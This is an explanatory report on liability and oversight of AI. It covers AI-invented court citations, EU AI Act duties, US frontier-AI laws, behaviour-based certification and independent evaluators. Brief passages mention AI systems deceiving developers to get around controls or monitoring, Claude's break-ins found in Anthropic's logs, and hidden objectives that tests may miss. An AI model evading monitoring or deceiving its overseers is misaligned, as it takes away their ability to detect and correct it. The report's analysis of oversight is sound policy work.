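Courts have also dealt with many lawyers who filed citations invented by AI. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

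That count includes more than punished lawyers. Of the nine decisions in the database dated 30 April 2026, six concerned people representing themselves, and only one imposed a fine. In a Georgia case, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. The state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it.

Holding a lawyer responsible for an invented case is easier to defend than blaming a pilot for a confusing cockpit, because the lawyer could have prevented the error by looking the case up, which takes minutes, and deleting it. Courts can still take circumstances into account. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took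 responsibility for its errors anyway.

Doctors' liability is less settled. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor.

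### What the AI Act requires

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act divide oversight of high-risk systems between provider and deployer. High-risk systems include tools that assess people's creditworthiness, so these articles would cover the bank's loan tool.

Article 14 is mainly about design and requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, though the trial with the trained physicians suggests that awareness may not be enough. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also generally requires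 two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

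These articles connect monitoring with the power to intervene, which answers part of Green's criticism. They do not set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a regulator would have to argue that the two-second approvals described earlier were not effective oversight. Other laws, not these articles, determine who compensates an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejected.

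### What a company knows can be used against it

Monitoring can increase an organisation's responsibility, because a company that has seen a warning can no longer claim it did not know. Several of the Tumbler Ridge claims depend on the flag from June 2025. If OpenAI had never scanned its users' conversations, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to argue that the company knew of the danger. Anthropic likewise drew criticism for its delay in reporting the false police tip, which it had discovered by searching its records.

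The bank would face the same problem on a smaller scale. In the first example, its monitor raised 5,850 flags a month, of which 900 were correct. If staff have time to read only 1,000 of them, chosen at random, about 750 wrong answers will remain in the files with unread flags. A customer's lawyer who obtained those files could show that the bank's own system had flagged the error.

A cautious company may conclude that it is safer to monitor less, delete logs sooner or stop reviewers from putting their opinions in writing. Or it may report every flag so that nobody can accuse it of silence. Lawsuits make both choices more tempting. Before the latest Tumbler Ridge complaints in September, NPR had counted more than 30 US suits against AI companies over harms involving chatbot users, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

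The law can give companies less reason to stay ignorant of what their AI systems do. Negligence depends on what a careful company would have done, so Air Canada could not escape liability by leaving its chatbot unchecked. Article 26 makes monitoring a separate duty, so a deployer can't avoid the duty to suspend a dangerous system by not looking for problems. A court can also draw conclusions from missing evidence. When Air Canada produced nothing to contradict Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare, the tribunal inferred that the airline had no evidence of a different one.

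A minimum period for keeping logs helps only if it is long enough. Almost eight months passed between the alleged flag on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and the attack. A company that deleted its records after six months would have had no evidence left by then of what its staff had known.

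## How monitoring records enter certification and regulatory decisions

Certifiers and regulators use monitoring records to decide whether a system may go on sale and remain on sale. In certification, an authorised body finds that a system, or the process behind it, meets a stated standard. That finding assumes, for example, that customers receive the version the body examined. Monitoring tests whether such assumptions still hold. When regulators make a decision such as a recall, they exercise legal authority and judge how much risk is acceptable.

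### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US regulators certified Volkswagen's diesel cars using laboratory tests, in which a car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other up to 20 times. Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the emission controls only during the test.

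The road measurements showed that emissions were too high, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Volkswagen admitted installing the software only after that, according to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015.

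The comparison worked because the researchers could measure the same gas on the road and in the laboratory, and check it against a legal limit. The bank could similarly compare the rate of wrong fee quotes in the provider's tests with the rate in real conversations. There is no comparable way to measure a hidden aim, which may never show in either setting.

### What a management-system certificate covers

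Some certificates cover an organisation rather than a product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning a company's policies and procedures for AI. A certified company must show an outside auditor that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits its own procedures and corrects the faults it finds.

The standard sets no maximum error rate. Two certified software companies could both show that they measure errors and record what they decide about them, even if one sells an assistant that misstates one fee in 10,000 and the other sells one that misstates one in 20. The certificate still provides some evidence of quality, though weak, because a company that investigates complaints is more likely to find an outdated fee table. A bank that wants to know how often the assistant is wrong should ask for the measurements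 and check which products the certificate covers.

### From log to recall under the EU AI Act

Suppose the software company also supplies the bank's loan tool. Most of the AI Act's monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, which include the loan tool but generally not an assistant that quotes fees.

The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, changed the dates. The table follows its text in the Official Journal of the European Union.

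| Article | Subject | Formally applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Automatic logs | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 43 | Conformity assessment | 2 August 2026 |
| 72 | Post-market monitoring | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Serious-incident reports | 2 August 2026 |

The last three dates are misleading because those articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The most natural reading is that the software company has none of these duties before December 2027.

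The EU AI Act's high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the new date they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a company sells a loan tool in 2026 and leaves the design alone, the tool stays outside these rules, which gives the company a reason to put off improvements.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a copy of the article published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists three purposes for the logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring, and letting the deployer monitor the system in operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their physical features, so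 the software company must work out which events to log for the loan tool.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. A log might show that a loan tool recommended a refusal and an employee confirmed it, but not whether the employee opened the applicant's file.

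Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers carry out their own conformity assessment for credit scoring, hiring and most other listed uses, without an outside body (text of the Act on SpringLex). Providers of biometric systems may have to use an outside body, depending on whether they have fully applied the relevant standards, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. AI in medical devices follows the assessment procedure in device law.

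A harmonised standard is one drafted at the Commission's request and published in the Official Journal. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management systems, had appeared by then. The software company therefore has a standard to follow in organising its work, but not yet one that covers how accurate its loan tool must be.

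A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Art of Service, a compliance publisher, explains that changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work similarly.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, on post-market monitoring, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Much of that data must come from deployers. When a bank uses another company's credit-scoring software, for example, the bank sees which borrowers default and the software company does not, though neither sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

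The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for credit scoring. The stated aim is to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. But two providers of loan tools may then measure different things, and an authority will struggle to compare their records.

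Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established that its system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination by a loan tool would qualify. But a company may never detect that discrimination if it doesn't compare results across groups of applicants.

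Most providers report to a national authority, but the Omnibus gave the European AI Office, part of the Commission, sole supervision of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The software company rents its model, so it would report to its national authority.

An authority that has reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it, and can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 82, if the evaluation finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, the authority must require the company to remove that risk, so a system that has passed its conformity assessment can still be recalled.

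For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data. An order to keep data could stop a company from deleting logs after the legal minimum of six months, if the office knows early enough that it needs them. The office can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate.

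### State laws for the largest AI developers

The high-risk rules depend on how someone uses a system. Three US states have instead passed laws aimed at the companies that develop the most powerful models. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
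|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and its internal monitoring records could prove the failure. This may encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because logs can show whether a developer kept a promise to review every flagged run within a day, but not whether it kept a promise of "appropriate" review.

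California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer can report only the deceptions it discovers.

Under New York's shorter deadline, regulators should learn of incidents sooner, probably in less detail. Neither deadline requires a company to look for incidents. The evidence of Claude's break-ins was in Anthropic's logs for months before anyone searched for it, and a reporting period that starts at discovery would not have begun during those months.

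The Illinois audits add an outside reviewer, but their value will depend on what the auditors examine. If they compare a developer's conduct with its framework, they can establish whether the company kept its promises. They would also have to assess the framework itself to say whether those promises were enough.

### Whether outsiders can check what the rules ask for

Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 governance instruments on this question. The instruments include binding laws and voluntary codes from 13 jurisdictions. For comparison, they also include a vetoed Californian bill (SB 1047), a United Nations resolution, the developers' own safety frameworks and an earlier recommendation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

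For each instrument, the assessment covered what developers are asked to do, what must be true of a model for that to be possible, what evidence is accepted, and how much access to the model that evidence requires. It then compared this access with what outside evaluators usually get. Green means that outsiders can routinely check the claims, amber that they could with specially arranged access, and red that they would need access they do not have.

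Their table has three red ratings, for SB 53, SB 1047 and the AI Act's rules on oversight and conformity assessment. It also has 16 amber ratings, one rating split between green and amber, and one instrument without a rating. The text gives the number of reds as four, apparently because it lists SB 1047 twice.

Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, received the split rating of green and amber. It was rated green because it tests properties such as bias and robustness to specified inputs, which an outsider can retest, and amber because it does not measure hidden objectives or deception.

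These ratings are better read as an argument than as a measurement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They report no test of whether two people rating independently would agree. One of the four rows they checked is SB 53, which they still wrongly describe as having no civil penalties.

The second step leaves the most room for disagreement. SB 53 asks developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk. Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful description requires evidence that the model has no hidden objectives, so they choose a red rating. Someone who thinks the law asks only for an honest account of the developer's methods could reasonably choose amber. Seth and Sankarapu test some alternative ratings and still reach their main finding, that no instrument limits itself entirely to claims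 that outsiders can now check.

### Setting a failure rate and testing for it

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that the AI Act and similar frameworks do not quantify acceptable risk, and that current AI standards deal almost entirely with process. They propose a certificate based on behaviour. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the domain of inputs that the certificate covers, ε. The developer then runs a statistical test, which the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

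Their example is a camera system that makes a car brake for pedestrians. The test needs no access to the system's internals, but it does need the confidence that the system assigns to each possible answer. It runs as follows:

1. Take a picture of a pedestrian that the system classifies correctly, and make many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer.
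3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, try to rescale them so that they do.
4. From their average and spread, calculate the probability that a score would be high enough to cause a wrong classification.
5. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results, and add a margin for the pictures not sampled.

The test uses a normal distribution to estimate the chance of failures that have not been observed. Suppose 1,000 copies of one picture give wrong-answer scores that average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a score of 0.50 would cause an error. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so under a normal distribution the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion.

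That figure comes almost entirely from the assumption, because 1,000 such scores would seldom include one even four standard deviations above the average. Suppose one copy in 10,000 provokes a completely different response, and the car fails to detect the pedestrian. A sample of 1,000 would contain no such copy about 90% of the time. The scores would then look normal, and the estimate would be 100,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

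The margin in the last step creates a different problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which for n pictures and a confidence level of 1 − α gives

margin = √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n)

For the braking system, Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They note that a developer can calculate the required sample in advance, but they don't give the result. Reducing the margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures, or 73 years of testing at a billion pictures a second. With a simple count of independent trials, about 4.6 billion without a failure would be enough. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because it doesn't account for how rare failures are. The limit is also per hour of driving, while the test gives a probability per picture, so comparing them requires a conversion.

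The method is more promising for less extreme limits. On aviation networks of about 300 neurons, small enough to calculate the true values exactly, its estimates were within 1% of those values and took under 16 minutes. With language models and random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check, which removes the formal guarantee. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values in the reported comparison. An error of that size hardly matters if the limit is 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl report no measurements for the braking system itself.

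When the scores are not normally distributed, the suggested options are to narrow the domain until they are, or to check every possible input, which is rarely feasible. For example, a developer testing a language model might replace random typing errors with substitutions of similar words. A bank using the model would then have a certificate that covers customers who choose unusual words but not customers who type badly.

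The test also starts only from pictures that the system already classifies correctly, so a system that missed one pedestrian in ten in perfect conditions could still pass. It does not cover deliberate attacks, unfairness between groups or conditions outside the domain.

Monitoring would have a definite job under this scheme. Levy and Perl divide the total risk among conditions such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

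total failure rate ≈ sum over conditions of (how often the condition occurs × probability of failure in it)

Records from the road can show how often each condition occurs and whether cars encounter conditions outside the certified domain. If they do, or if the developer materially updates the system, the developer must repeat the test.

Experiments cannot determine what the limit δ should be. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which is set by accepting some deaths in return for mobility. For the loan tool, an authority would have to weigh applicants whom the tool wrongly refuses against borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. A very strict limit might also keep out a tool that makes fewer mistakes than the bank's staff. People who bear different shares of these harms will choose different limits. Levy and Perl therefore want the authority to set the limit in public before testing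 begins, rather than leave it to the developer. They say no major jurisdiction has done so.

### Safety cases and the conditions for withdrawing approval

A safety case is a structured argument of the kind Waymo relies on before it releases software. It can combine types of evidence that would each be too weak alone, and it can specify in advance which observations would end the approval.

Suppose the bank's board judges that the assistant can quote fees without a human check as long as it misstates fewer than one in 1,000. The argument that the assistant meets this limit might look like this.

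| Evidence | What it supports | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A code review shows that the assistant copies fees from a checked table | Errors should be rare even for unusual questions | Engineers change how the assistant finds fees |
| 6,000 varied test questions produced no errors | The error rate is below 0.05% on questions of this kind | A new model or a new range of products |
| Staff check 1,000 randomly chosen fee quotes each month | The rate stays low in real use | Errors in the sample |

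The bank must decide how many errors in the monthly sample should bring back the human check. If it chooses four and the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the sample will contain four or more errors by chance in about 2% of months, which means this will happen at least once in roughly one year in five. If a faulty update raises the rate to five in 1,000, the sample will reach four errors in about 73% of months, so the bank has a 93% chance of reacting within two months.

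A threshold of two errors would catch the faulty update 96% of the time in a single month. But an assistant whose true error rate was exactly at the acceptable limit would also reach that threshold by chance in about a quarter of months. The bank could therefore investigate after two errors and restore the human check after four. It should set both thresholds before the first sample, so that nobody can choose them to excuse a bad result, and name the person who must act on them.

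The limit should apply to wrong fees from any cause, because repairing one fault does not prove that the behaviour has stopped, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. Some events should suspend the approval regardless of the number of wrong fees. Examples are an unannounced change of model and a month in which reviewers miss errors that the bank planted to test them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

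A safety case written by a developer still needs someone else to check it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to its own staff's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

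OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters most when a release is near, because a report published afterwards can't inform the release decision. Redactions would damage trust less if the assessors could always state whether the missing passages affected their conclusions.

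METR's staff at Anthropic have access similar to that of bank examiners, but they lack the same authority. A bank examiner works for a supervisor that can order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff, who are at Anthropic by agreement, can publish a warning but cannot stop a release.

Their access does let them examine how the records are produced. A regulator who saw only a monitor's reports could mistake gaps in the monitoring, like those METR found at OpenAI, for good behaviour.
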